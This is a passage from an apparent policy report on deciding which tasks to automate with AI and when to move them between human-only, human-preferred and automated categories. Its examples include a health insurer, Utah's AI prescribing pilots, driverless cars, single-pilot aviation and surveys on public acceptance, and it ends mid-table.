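Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that Canada's employment and transport agencies, its veterans' department and its federal police have all used the assessment, and that its designers have repeatedly revised the scoring. Because its use is compulsory, this adoption doesn't show that it sorts tasks well. The ratings in *The Delegation Divide* have better support. The two models agreed at 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and a person who rated 300 tasks without seeing their answers agreed with their consensus at 0.85. Raters can still agree and be wrong about what would happen if an agent did the work. Nobody seems to have tested whether organisations that use any of the five schemes make fewer mistakes than those that rely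 on a sensible manager.

### A procedure that begins with a veto

An organisation can take questions from all these schemes, provided that it asks them in the right order:

1. Does a law or principle require a person to do this task, or at least to approve the result?
2. If the answer leaves a choice, would a sign-off do enough good to justify its cost, compared with full automation?
3. What is the reason for the category, who owns the decision, and what would change it?

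A yes to the first question should work as a veto, because in a score other considerations could outweigh it. For example, a school's arithmetic exam has well-defined questions and easily checked answers, AI has an established record on such problems, and a wrong answer harms nobody. The HAIF matrix therefore puts the exam in Tier 4, although an exam taken by AI is worthless. Bara lets teams ban AI to keep up their skills, but the four ratings don't show when a ban is needed, so teams have to recognize that themselves.

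Vetoes can also be abused, because almost anyone can describe their own work as a matter of human judgment. Anyone who claims a veto should therefore have to name the legal provision or principle behind it, and say whether it would still apply to an AI that never made a mistake. If it wouldn't, the objection is about performance and belongs under the second question.

Some vetoes exclude AI from a task entirely, while others exclude only full automation. For example, if a rule requires a professional to approve a treatment plan, AI can still draft the plan. The rule makes the task at least human-preferred, though the organisation can still require more human involvement.

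To make the comparison under the second question, the organisation needs to estimate how many errors a reviewer would correct and how many she would introduce, and to judge whether she could find out anything that the AI couldn't. It should then consider who suffers from the remaining errors, whether anyone can undo them, and how long people would have to wait for a human. If it has no figures, it should start by requiring a reviewer's sign-off and recording every change that reviewers make, because those records will supply the figures. If correcting the AI's drafts takes longer than doing the work from scratch, people should do the work themselves until a set date, when the organisation tests the AI again.

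The written record can be short. For an automated payment, it might give the spending limit, how that limit was calculated, the name of the manager who can suspend the system, and the error rate at which she must do so. A team can answer the question of what would change the category with "Nothing, unless the law changes", but "if circumstances change" is too vague because nobody could tell when that had happened. The paperwork need not take long. Bara's imaginary team of six spends about half an hour classifying its work for each two-week cycle, though a real team may well be slower at first.

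### A health insurer in California

A health insurer is a useful test of the three categories because its tasks range from typing to decisions about medical care. The table shows one defensible way to sort seven of them.

| Task | Category | Deciding reason | Owner | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims | Full automation | Nobody is owed a human typist | Operations manager | Entry errors that affect payments |
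| Paying small claims | Full automation up to a limit | Review would cost more than it saves | Head of claims | Rising overpayments or abuse of the limit |
| Denying treatment as unnecessary | Human-only | State law | Medical director | A change in the law |
| Flagging fraud | Full automation for the flag, human-preferred for any action | A flag alone should harm nobody | Head of investigations | Evidence that flags settle the outcome |
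| Writing to a bereaved family | Human-only for the condolence | The human act is the point | Head of customer service | Families saying that they don't mind |
| Hearing appeals | Human-only | The right to a human decision | Appeals manager outside the claims department | Members freely choosing an automated appeal |
| Setting claims policy | Human-only | The directors' authority | The board | A change in who holds that authority |

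Entering claims is the easiest task to classify. Software can check that dates, totals and policy numbers are consistent, and people can deal with illegible forms. Choosing a diagnosis code from a doctor's notes is a separate task, even if the same clerk used to do both, because a wrong code can lead to a mistaken refusal that looks correct.

Suppose a human review of a small claim costs $8, the AI wrongly pays 2% of claims, and a reviewer would catch half of those. Review then saves an average of 1% of a claim's value, so it is worthwhile only for claims above $800. The limit should be somewhat higher if the reviewer also stops some correct payments. This calculation leaves out wrong refusals, where the patient loses money instead of the insurer. The software can pay the claims it accepts and send the rest to a person, which makes refusing a small claim a human-preferred task.

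Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has forbidden health plans and insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make those decisions. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

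Under that law, AI can still collect the records and draft the letter. The determination is human-only, so the insurer needs evidence that the clinician made it, such as a conclusion the clinician wrote down before seeing the software's recommendation. Automatic approvals are easier to defend, since the ban on software concerns denials, delays and changes. But the law also reserves determinations of medical necessity to clinicians in general terms, so an insurer should get legal advice before assuming that it can automate approvals.

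The sharpest disagreement with a scoring scheme is over the letter to a bereaved family. If the letter is moderately well defined and would do little harm if it went wrong, the HAIF matrix puts it in Tier 2 once AI has an established record, so an employee would review an AI draft. Yet the family may take the sympathy as worthless once they know AI wrote it. The insurer can separate the condolence, which an employee should write, from the statement of what the policy will pay, which AI can draft for approval. If nobody has time to write the condolence, a plain and accurate statement seems better than automated sympathy.

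Appeals need a person partly because they justify some of the automation elsewhere. The insurer can defend a mistaken refusal more easily if the member can appeal to someone who will review it afresh. A similar model with the same records might only repeat the mistake.

Sorting tasks one at a time can miss how one task prepares people for another, a problem that the rubric from Irons and colleagues points to. Somebody who hears appeals needs to know what an ordinary claim looks like, so trainees should handle a small share of routine claims even if software could pay all of those claims.

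Choosing the $800 limit or the score above which software flags a claim for fraud counts as setting claims policy, even if neither is in the document that the board approves. Lowering that score to catch more fraud also means that a larger number of honest members will face questions, so an engineer should need the owner's approval before doing it.

### How finely to split a task

How an organisation divides work into tasks can change which category the work falls into. An insurer could divide a treatment denial into summarising the records, comparing them with clinical guidelines, recommending an answer and confirming it. The first three tasks look like good candidates for automation when considered separately. But if the insurer automates all three, the human-only task is reduced to a clinician signing off a recommendation based on a summary that nobody has checked.

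Canada looks at the whole decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any system that contributes to an administrative decision, even when an official makes the final decision. This includes a system that summarizes a client's information if an official uses the summary to determine eligibility, but not one that only does simple calculations or checks for missing fields.

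Similarly, the insurer can classify the decision before classifying its steps. Any step that could settle the outcome then needs at least as much human involvement as the decision itself, unless the person deciding can go back to the original evidence and does so.

Splitting a task into many small steps also hides errors. If five automated steps are each wrong in 1% of cases, each may pass a test that allows a 1% error rate. But if the errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one, 4.9% of cases will contain at least one error. The insurer therefore has to test the final result as well as the steps.

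Dividing work too coarsely is also wasteful. If "handling claims" were a single task, the law on medical necessity would reserve all of it for clinicians, who would end up typing in policy numbers. A reasonable rule is to split work where the reason for human involvement changes. That reason is different for denying care than for paying a $60 bill, so they are separate tasks even when one employee does both.

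The sorting of tasks into these categories won't last, because firms rearrange work around new tools. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, where interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. A firm should therefore review its classification when it reorganises.

### Screening that settles the outcome

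A step that only sorts cases can still decide them if one queue gets a quick, friendly reading and another gets a suspicious one. The UK Home Office used a tool to sort visa applications into streams. *When is a decision automated* recounts the Home Office's defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office promised a review and stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear a legal challenge, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

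*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that human involvement in recruitment screening "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly". Canada's guide also covers résumé screening, along with fraud probability estimates and sorting applications by machine-defined criteria. It exempts sorting by fixed legal criteria such as age or province of residence, which is sensible because the legislature has already made the choice.

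For the insurer, this matters most for fraud flags. A flag that places a claim on an investigator's list harms nobody as long as the claim proceeds as usual. If the flag also stops payment, the software has made a decision with immediate effects, as Uber's did when it suspended drivers. The insurer should either have a person approve each hold or treat automatic holds as a separate, fully automated task and justify them. Queues for treatment requests need even more care, because a score that sends some requests to a slower queue when the treatment looks unnecessary may be the kind of delay that California forbids software to impose.

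The insurer can test how much a flag influences investigators by hiding it on a random half of the flagged claims and mixing those claims with ordinary ones. If investigators reject 30% of the claims they know were flagged but only 10% of those with the flag hidden, the flag is causing many of the rejections. The 30% might still be the more accurate figure, since a flag can draw attention to a real problem, but the insurer could no longer claim that the investigators decided independently.

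### When the people sorting stand to gain

Managers who classify tasks may get credit for the savings, while the people affected by errors have no say in the classification. Canadian government departments complete their own assessments, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that knows little about its system may therefore get a lower impact level than one that has investigated it. An organisation that borrows the questionnaire should instead give unknown answers the highest score, which would also encourage people to find out.

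Canada requires departments to publish the results, so outsiders can challenge an implausible score. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems. Departments could then check the original classification against what happened later.

Staff have a stake in the classification too. A claims assessor who fears for her job has a reason to say that every claim requires judgment, but she may also be the only person who knows which claims do. The insurer should still include her and her manager. It can ask each of them, and someone with no stake in the result, to classify the tasks separately, then spend its time on the tasks where they disagree. For appeals and denials, it should also ask some members.

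### What people already bring to AI

Many workers will have begun sorting their own tasks before their employer produces a list. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude's consumer website from two weeks in April and May 2026. An AI classifier sorted the tasks into four tiers by how reversible they were, who would see the result and how much harm could follow. Of the conversations it could assess, 20% were ephemeral, 24% operational, 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes.

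The last two add up to 56% of the conversations that contained a task to assess. About a third of all conversations contained none, so the two make up about 37% of the total. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% of conversations were high-stakes, including work on contracts and regulatory filings.

The person led and AI assisted in 72% of conversations (H4 on the Human Agency Scale). Only 18.2% were at H1 or H2, the two lowest levels, but these were much more common where the output was well specified and mistakes were easy to catch, reaching 58.7% for making presentations and 53.3% for converting document formats. The share of people who used AI's output without changing it fell from 21% on ephemeral tasks to 13% on high-stakes ones. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were also nearly twice as long, at 12.4 turns against 6.5.

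This looks like a rough version of the sorting that HAIF recommends, by people who have probably never heard of it. It is weaker evidence that they would handle an employer's tasks well. On a chat website, someone has to type each request, and the sample excluded Claude's agent products, where people are more likely to hand over a whole job. The researchers also checked the classifier's labels only lightly. They refined its instructions until it matched their own labels on ten conversations for each measure, which doesn't show how often it would match them on new conversations.

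A person can also lead a conversation with an AI without having the authority to sign off on the result. An insurance clerk might spend twelve turns improving a denial letter and count as firmly in charge, although California law gives her no authority to deny the treatment. Another clerk might paste in a member's records, ask for a summary and pass it to the clinician without mentioning AI. To get a realistic list of tasks, an insurer should therefore ask its staff what they already use AI for, and promise not to punish honest answers, before it decides which uses to allow.

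## Moving tasks between categories as AI improves

A list of permitted uses reflects what AI could do when staff wrote it. Within a year, the insurer's model will probably read claims better than it does now, and the supplier may have replaced it more than once. Promotion means moving a task towards less human involvement, and demotion means the reverse. Better AI is a reason to promote a task only if the objection to automating it was about the AI's performance. For such tasks, the insurer should decide what evidence would be enough before it sees the results, because a manager who sets the standard afterwards can usually find one that the results meet.

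### Why a benchmark score is weak evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. The questions are usually complete and legible, whereas a real claim may have a page missing. Most scores count every mistake equally, though one wrongful refusal of treatment can matter more than fifty misspelt names. The questions may also have been in the model's training data.

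A test in the right field can still measure the wrong task. Doctronic, a health technology company, wanted permission for its AI to renew prescriptions in Utah without a doctor. Its proposal, attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. But in a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis. The AI has to notice a new side effect, an overdue blood test or a clash with another drug, and the urgent-care figures are weak evidence of how often it would notice these problems.

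Benchmarks are still useful for choosing which tasks to try next, and a sharp fall in a model's score is a good reason to review the tasks that model already does. But the evidence for promoting a task should come from the organisation's own cases, as Bara's rule on new types of task requires.

### The rule of three

If an AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

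Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* cases contain no serious error, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

| Cases with no serious error | The true rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The result is an upper limit, so an AI with 100 clean cases may be almost perfect or may make a serious error in one case in forty. A record with one serious error is still useful. The error raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so one serious error in 500 cases still puts the rate below about 1%.

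The rule is easy to misuse because it assumes that every error has been found. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, 100 apparently clean cases show a rate below 6%, not 3%. Some errors also take time to appear. A reaction to a drug may begin weeks after the prescription, so a company that enrols its first hundred patients in a fortnight cannot yet count them all as free of errors.

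Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. An AI that makes serious errors in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of completing 100 cases without one. If an organisation gives ten such systems the same trial, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. A supplier that restarts the count after every failure gets the same advantage, so the record should include the failed attempts.

### When the supplier changes the model

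The calculation treats *p* as fixed, but a new version of the model has its own error rate and may fail on cases the old one handled well. The strict response is to restart the count from zero with each new version. This is safe, but a task that needs six months of evidence could then never be promoted if the supplier updates its model every three months.

It takes less work to run the new version on stored cases before it goes live and examine every answer that differs from the old version's. Suppose the versions agree on 980 of 1,000 old claims, and people find no new serious errors among the other 20. By the rule of three, the update has probably introduced serious errors in fewer than 0.3% of claims, provided the old claims resemble current ones. The insurer could then keep the task in its current category and check more of the results for a few weeks. If the new version does worse on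 one kind of claim, only that kind needs to start again.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The insurer should treat its own changes the same way, because new instructions to the model or a new source of records can alter the results as much as a new version of the model can.

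### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company's product if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, lets an AI write new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

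By this report's definitions, the task is close to human-preferred in the first stage and fully automated from the second stage on, because the review then comes after the prescription and can't serve as approval for it. Doctronic's renewals follow the same pattern with larger numbers.

| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals, as first agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves every case first | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
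| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physician reviews a sample | Weekly | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Limit shown by a clean record when automation begins | 3% | 1.2% |
| Limit shown by a clean record when sampling begins | 0.6% | 0.24% |

New prescriptions need less evidence than renewals, even though the state says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility. The drugs explain much of the difference. Nolla's AI can choose only among low-risk treatments applied to the skin, while Doctronic's original list included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. A 3% limit on serious errors seems tolerable for a cream that a patient can stop using but would be alarming for a blood thinner.

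A pilot of this kind must also meet conditions on accuracy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can apply to leave the first stage only after its AI has agreed with physicians in at least 95% of cases and missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a patient whom the AI must not treat, such as someone who is pregnant or under 18. The *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter review of early prescriptions than ASCO AI in Oncology does, with two independent physicians approving each one. Its second-stage reviews are looser, weekly instead of daily, and it has monthly samples in the third stage.

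If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Agreement also doesn't prove that the AI is right, since physicians who see its recommendation first may be inclined to accept it. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's claim that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but that figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

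The rule on hard stops is better because it singles out dangerous failures, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many patients should have been stopped. If only ten of the first 300 were pregnant or under age, catching all ten would show only that the AI misses fewer than about 26% of such patients. Waiting for more of these cases would take a long time, but testers can instead submit made-up patients who should be blocked. Utah has outside auditors stress-test the safeguards.

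The renewals pilot originally had a similar weakness, because 250 patients of any kind were enough to complete the first phase. If only 20 of them took blood thinners, the error rate for that group could plausibly have been as high as 14% even if the pilot had recorded no errors. The Utah Department of Commerce now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group can advance, and its office must still approve the move. The department also removed flecainide and the painkiller ingredient butalbital from the list. Promoting one group at a time is slower, but it prevents difficult cases from advancing on the strength of good results in easier, more common ones.

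Results so far are limited. After about three months of operation, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the company had rated the AI's disagreements with clinicians as minor to moderate in risk at worst. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The pilot was still in its first phase, in which a clinician had to authorise every prescription, so these results are not direct evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

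The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot at once in a letter to the office on 20 April, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal.

That answers the argument for immediate suspension, but not the concern about the next phase. Doctronic's original proposal listed what reviewers would measure, including how often they agreed with the AI, but set no passing mark. The board had good reason to want one before the second phase, and the 95% threshold in the state's later account of new-prescription pilots is an improvement.

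A physician's name stays on every prescription even after physicians stop approving them individually. This could create the moral crumple zone that Elish described, with a doctor held responsible for decisions they never saw. The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with Doctronic partly guards against this. Under it, the licensing division will not discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, though patients can still sue. Federal rules may also be an obstacle, since Utah can waive only its own. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

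### Driverless cars on California's roads

For years, California has approved driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which lets the public use the cars. A state commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

The state has also moved driverless cars back to an earlier stage. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver but let it keep its permit to test with a driver, which returned the company to the first stage.

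Waymo's record is much longer. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends partly on which human drivers it counts as comparable. But a difference that large over that distance is strong evidence, and it comes from the task itself rather than a test resembling it.

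Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and applied the same reasoning as the rule of three. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A regulator who required that proof before allowing any deployment would never get it, because only a deployed fleet could drive that far.

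On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

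The bar is compatible with the 82% figure because an average over all roads is weak evidence about a rare situation on one kind of road. Ignoring a police roadblock could be disastrous even if it did no damage this time, so California was right not to wait for a crash. It also demoted only the part of the task where the fault had appeared, which kept the safety benefit on city streets if Waymo's figures are accurate. An insurer whose AI misreads claims from one hospital could likewise send that hospital's claims back to people and keep automating the rest.

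### The second pilot

European aviation regulators recently turned down a proposal from aircraft makers to let one pilot fly an airliner during the cruise while the other rested away from the controls. The makers had also proposed possibly moving later to a single pilot for the whole flight. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could yet sufficiently demonstrate that the cruise arrangement was as safe as having two pilots at work.

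The difficulties mostly concerned the second pilot's role when something goes wrong. A pilot alone at the controls may fall ill or fall asleep, and has nobody to catch mistakes. A colleague woken in an emergency needs time to become alert and understand the situation. Automation that flies the plane well at cruise does not solve these problems.

The burden of proof was decisive. An airline would need 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show, from flight records alone, that an arrangement causes fewer than one fatal accident in five million flights. No trial could include that many flights, so manufacturers have to rely on simulator studies and an analysis of each way the system could fail. This strict standard is reasonable because two pilots already fly very safely, and passengers would take on a new risk mainly to save the airline money.

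A decision not to automate a task further need not be permanent. Airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, but in 1981 a US presidential task force accepted that new designs could fly safely with a crew of two. An organisation that refuses to reclassify a task should therefore say what is missing, rather than just "not yet", so that engineers know what to work on. If it rejects single-pilot airliners, for example, it could ask engineers to show that the pilot's collapse would not endanger the aircraft.

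### How people promote coding agents

Tasks usually move to a more automated category without a regulator's involvement or a meeting to decide it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve its actions one by one or let it proceed without asking. New users had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions.

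Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one human message and the next. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching the agent, stepping in when something looks wrong. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is a move from level 5 to level 6.

Some of them had probably learned which work the agent does well, and that is the kind of evidence that should support a promotion. Others may have got tired of clicking. The measurements can't be used to tell these groups apart, because they record how much freedom people gave the agent and not whether the resulting software was better. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so that those who remained were the more trusting ones.

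The longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they lengthened fairly steadily instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that the boundary between categories was moving because of users' habits and trust as well as the models' capability. An employer that allows such agents should treat automatic approval as a move to a more automated category, record who switched it on and for what kind of work, and require approval for some actions, such as deleting customer data, without letting individual users turn that requirement off.

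### Slow promotion and fast demotion

Bara proposes explicit rules for moving tasks in both directions. Under HAIF, a task must spend at least three work cycles at Tier 1 before it can move to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3, and eight more before Tier 4. The error rate must stay below the tier's limit, with no critical error in the period. Somebody must also confirm that the team has the people and time to do the checks the new tier requires. With two-week cycles, moving from Tier 1 to Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks.

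A task is demoted immediately after a critical error, after two consecutive cycles with too many ordinary errors, or when the team no longer has the capacity to check the work. Any team member can trigger the demotion without approval. Demotion is deliberately faster than promotion because teams under pressure to deliver tend to hand over too much too soon. Letting junior employees trigger it is probably the best part of the scheme, since they may see the failures before any manager does.

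The cycle counts are weaker because a cycle is a period of time, and the number of results checked in it can vary. Eight clean cycles with ten checked results each show a critical error rate below about 4%. With 1,000 checked results each, they show a rate below 0.04%. An organisation should restate the rule as a number of checked results but keep a minimum period, so that the record includes month ends, holidays and other times when its work is unusual.

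In Bara's example, the imaginary software team had promoted the writing of unit tests, small programs that check whether other code works. The team sampled two of the five tests that AI wrote, and both were correct, but one of the three it didn't sample was faulty. The team then raised its sampling rate from 15% to 25%, but a quarter of five tests is only one or two. With so few tests, checking all of them would take little work and find much more.

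High volumes cause the opposite problem. Suppose an AI handles 2,500 cases in each cycle and makes a critical error once in 10,000 cases. If every critical error is detected, the AI has only about a one-in-seven chance of completing eight cycles without one. The rule would usually block its promotion even if people made the same error three times as often.

One critical error is a good reason to pause automation of a task, but whether to return the task to people long term should depend on what people learn during the pause. If the cause is a fault that will recur, people should take over until someone has repaired it and tested the repair on similar cases. If the error was isolated and people would have made more such errors, keeping people on the task does harm. A pause helps only if staff can still do the work themselves.

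### Review dates and triggers

A review date requires somebody to reconsider a classification at a set time, whatever has happened, while a trigger requires a review when a particular event occurs. Legislators use both. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Utah initially limits each pilot to twelve months so that the state can gather data before permanently changing its law. The office may extend a pilot twice and must report to the legislature every year before 30 November.

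Utah also has triggers for problems that a yearly review would be far too slow to handle. Under the rules for new prescriptions, a company must report a serious injury, a critical failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and the report immediately returns the system to full physician review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* adds that the state can remove a company at once if it breaks the law or the agreement.

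Review dates matter for problems that set off no alarm. A system can get slightly worse each month without crossing a limit, and the person assigned to watch the figures may have changed jobs. A sampling check can also miss a fault for a while. If an AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and a new fault affects 2% of the total, there is a 67% chance that the first week's sample contains no faulty case and about a 20% chance that the first four weeks' samples contain none.

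The default when nobody acts also matters. When a Utah pilot's term ends, the exemption lapses and the ordinary rule applies again unless officials extend it. The Illinois ban on AI therapy, by contrast, continues until the legislature changes it. An expiry date suits a permission based on limited evidence, because a company that wants to continue must then produce more evidence. By the same logic, an expiry date suits a restriction justified only by AI's poor performance, so that the restriction ends unless somebody shows that AI still does the task badly.

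The insurer could review each automated task once a year, and sooner if the supplier changes the model, the mix of claims shifts or the error rate passes its limit.

### Moving too late

Most safeguards protect against moving a task toward automation too early, partly because the people this harms can complain. Moving a task too late can do as much harm, but people are much less likely to notice. Suppose a bank's staff decide 10,000 loan applications a month and get 3% wrong, while an AI would get 1% wrong. Each month of waiting causes 200 extra errors. If the AI would actually get 5% wrong, handing it the task causes 200 extra errors a month until the bank reverses the decision. The two mistakes are equally bad on these figures, and how quickly the bank finds out which one it is making matters most.

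An organization can test whether an AI is ready to take over a task before reclassifying it. Suppose the AI records an answer for each application before the manager decides, and nobody acts on that answer. A careful check of 300 cases should then find about three errors if the AI's error rate is 1% and about fifteen if it is 5%. The manager's own decisions on the same cases should contain about nine. This is usually enough to tell a good system from a bad one, but not to measure how often rare disasters happen.

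The case for waiting is stronger when an error can't be undone. A borrower who waits another month for a better system can usually recover from the delay, but a patient harmed by the wrong drug may not recover. Going without a drug can also harm patients, though. Nolla justifies its pilot by pointing to people who would otherwise wait a long time for treatment or never get it, and Doctronic hopes easier renewals will keep people on their medication.

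After three months of its pilot of AI prescription renewals, the Utah Department of Commerce had only anecdotes about benefits, such as help in several languages and at any hour, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases. It was reasonable to put safety first, but officials who know the risks of automating a task further and not the benefits will find it easy to leave the task in its current category, even when patients would be better off if it moved. Officials could start measuring how long patients wait and how many run out of medicine on the first day of a pilot, since neither measurement requires the AI to act alone.

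Unnecessary approvals cause delays that are hard to notice. An AI can improve so much that a reviewer introduces more errors than she corrects, while her manager still sees a careful employee with a full queue. At each review date, the organisation should therefore check a sample of the results she changed and count how many she made worse.

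## Moving tasks between categories as public acceptance changes

An insurer might find that its AI decides appeals more accurately than its managers do, but that most of its members still want a manager to decide. The insurer can't resolve this with more accuracy tests. It needs to know why the members object, whether they would still object after using the system, and how much their objection should count when other members would happily take a faster answer from a machine.

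### How much resistance would better AI remove?

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to separate performance-based objections to automation from principle-based ones across the US labour market. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated ten random occupations, first for current AI and then for an imagined AI that outperformed people at the job's core tasks and cost much less. The share of occupations that a majority supported automating rose from 30% in the first case to 58% in the second.

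A separate scale measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well the AI performs. Its seven statements include "this job should remain off-limits to machines" (quoted in Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026, *Morally Repugnant AI?*). Scores ran from 1 to 7, and an occupation counted as off limits if its average exceeded the neutral midpoint of 4 by more than the margin of error. 12% of occupations met that test.

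| Most repugnant to give to AI | Score | Least repugnant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

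Friis and Riley's figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that, for most occupations, resistance comes from doubts about performance that will fade as AI improves. At AI's current capabilities, 70% of occupations lacked majority public support for automation. Describing AI as better and cheaper produced majority support for another 28% of occupations, or about 40% of those that had lacked it, which left 42% without a majority. Only 12% of all occupations were morally off limits, so about 30% had neither majority support for automation nor a clear moral ban.

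The survey can't explain that middle group. Some respondents may not have believed in the imagined AI, and others may have wondered who would keep the savings. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* nevertheless tells business leaders that acceptance will follow as their models improve. That is optimistic even for the occupations that did switch, because the survey told people that the AI was better, while a real company would have to convince them.

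The results are also too coarse to classify a particular job. Each occupation received about 25 ratings on average, so the margin of error on its level of support is roughly 20 percentage points either way. Each occupation also includes many different tasks. A priest keeps accounts, writes sermons and sits with the dying, and a respondent who gives "clergy" a high score is probably thinking of the last.

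Downes and colleagues found much finer distinctions when they asked academics and communications professionals what they used generative AI for, and why. One academic would let AI pick out key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to create a whole show poster. Both accepted AI for one part of a job and rejected it for another, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the output.

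*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, an article from Poznań University of Economics and Business on the Friis and Riley survey, reports 94–96% support for AI as an aid to human work. This is only partly encouraging for the human-preferred category, because "an aid" suggests that the person still does most of the work, whereas on a human-preferred task AI may do most of it and the person may only check and approve.

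### What workers want to hand over

The people who do a job may feel differently from the public about automating it. WORKBank, the database that Shao and colleagues built from their survey, records how much workers want AI to do each task completely for them, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Few tasks averaged near either end of the scale, with 7% at 4 or more and 6% at 2 or less. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3.

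Workers who were open to automating a task mostly wanted time for more valuable work (69% of those responses). In spoken interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI in their work. Of these, 45% doubted that it was accurate or reliable, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% said it lacked human qualities. The most common complaint was therefore about how well AI performed in early 2025.

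Shao and colleagues combined the workers' wishes with experts' ratings of AI's capability to divide the tasks into four zones.

| | Experts rate AI's capability high | Experts rate AI's capability low |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want automation | "Green light": good candidates for AI agents | "R&D opportunity": worth researching |
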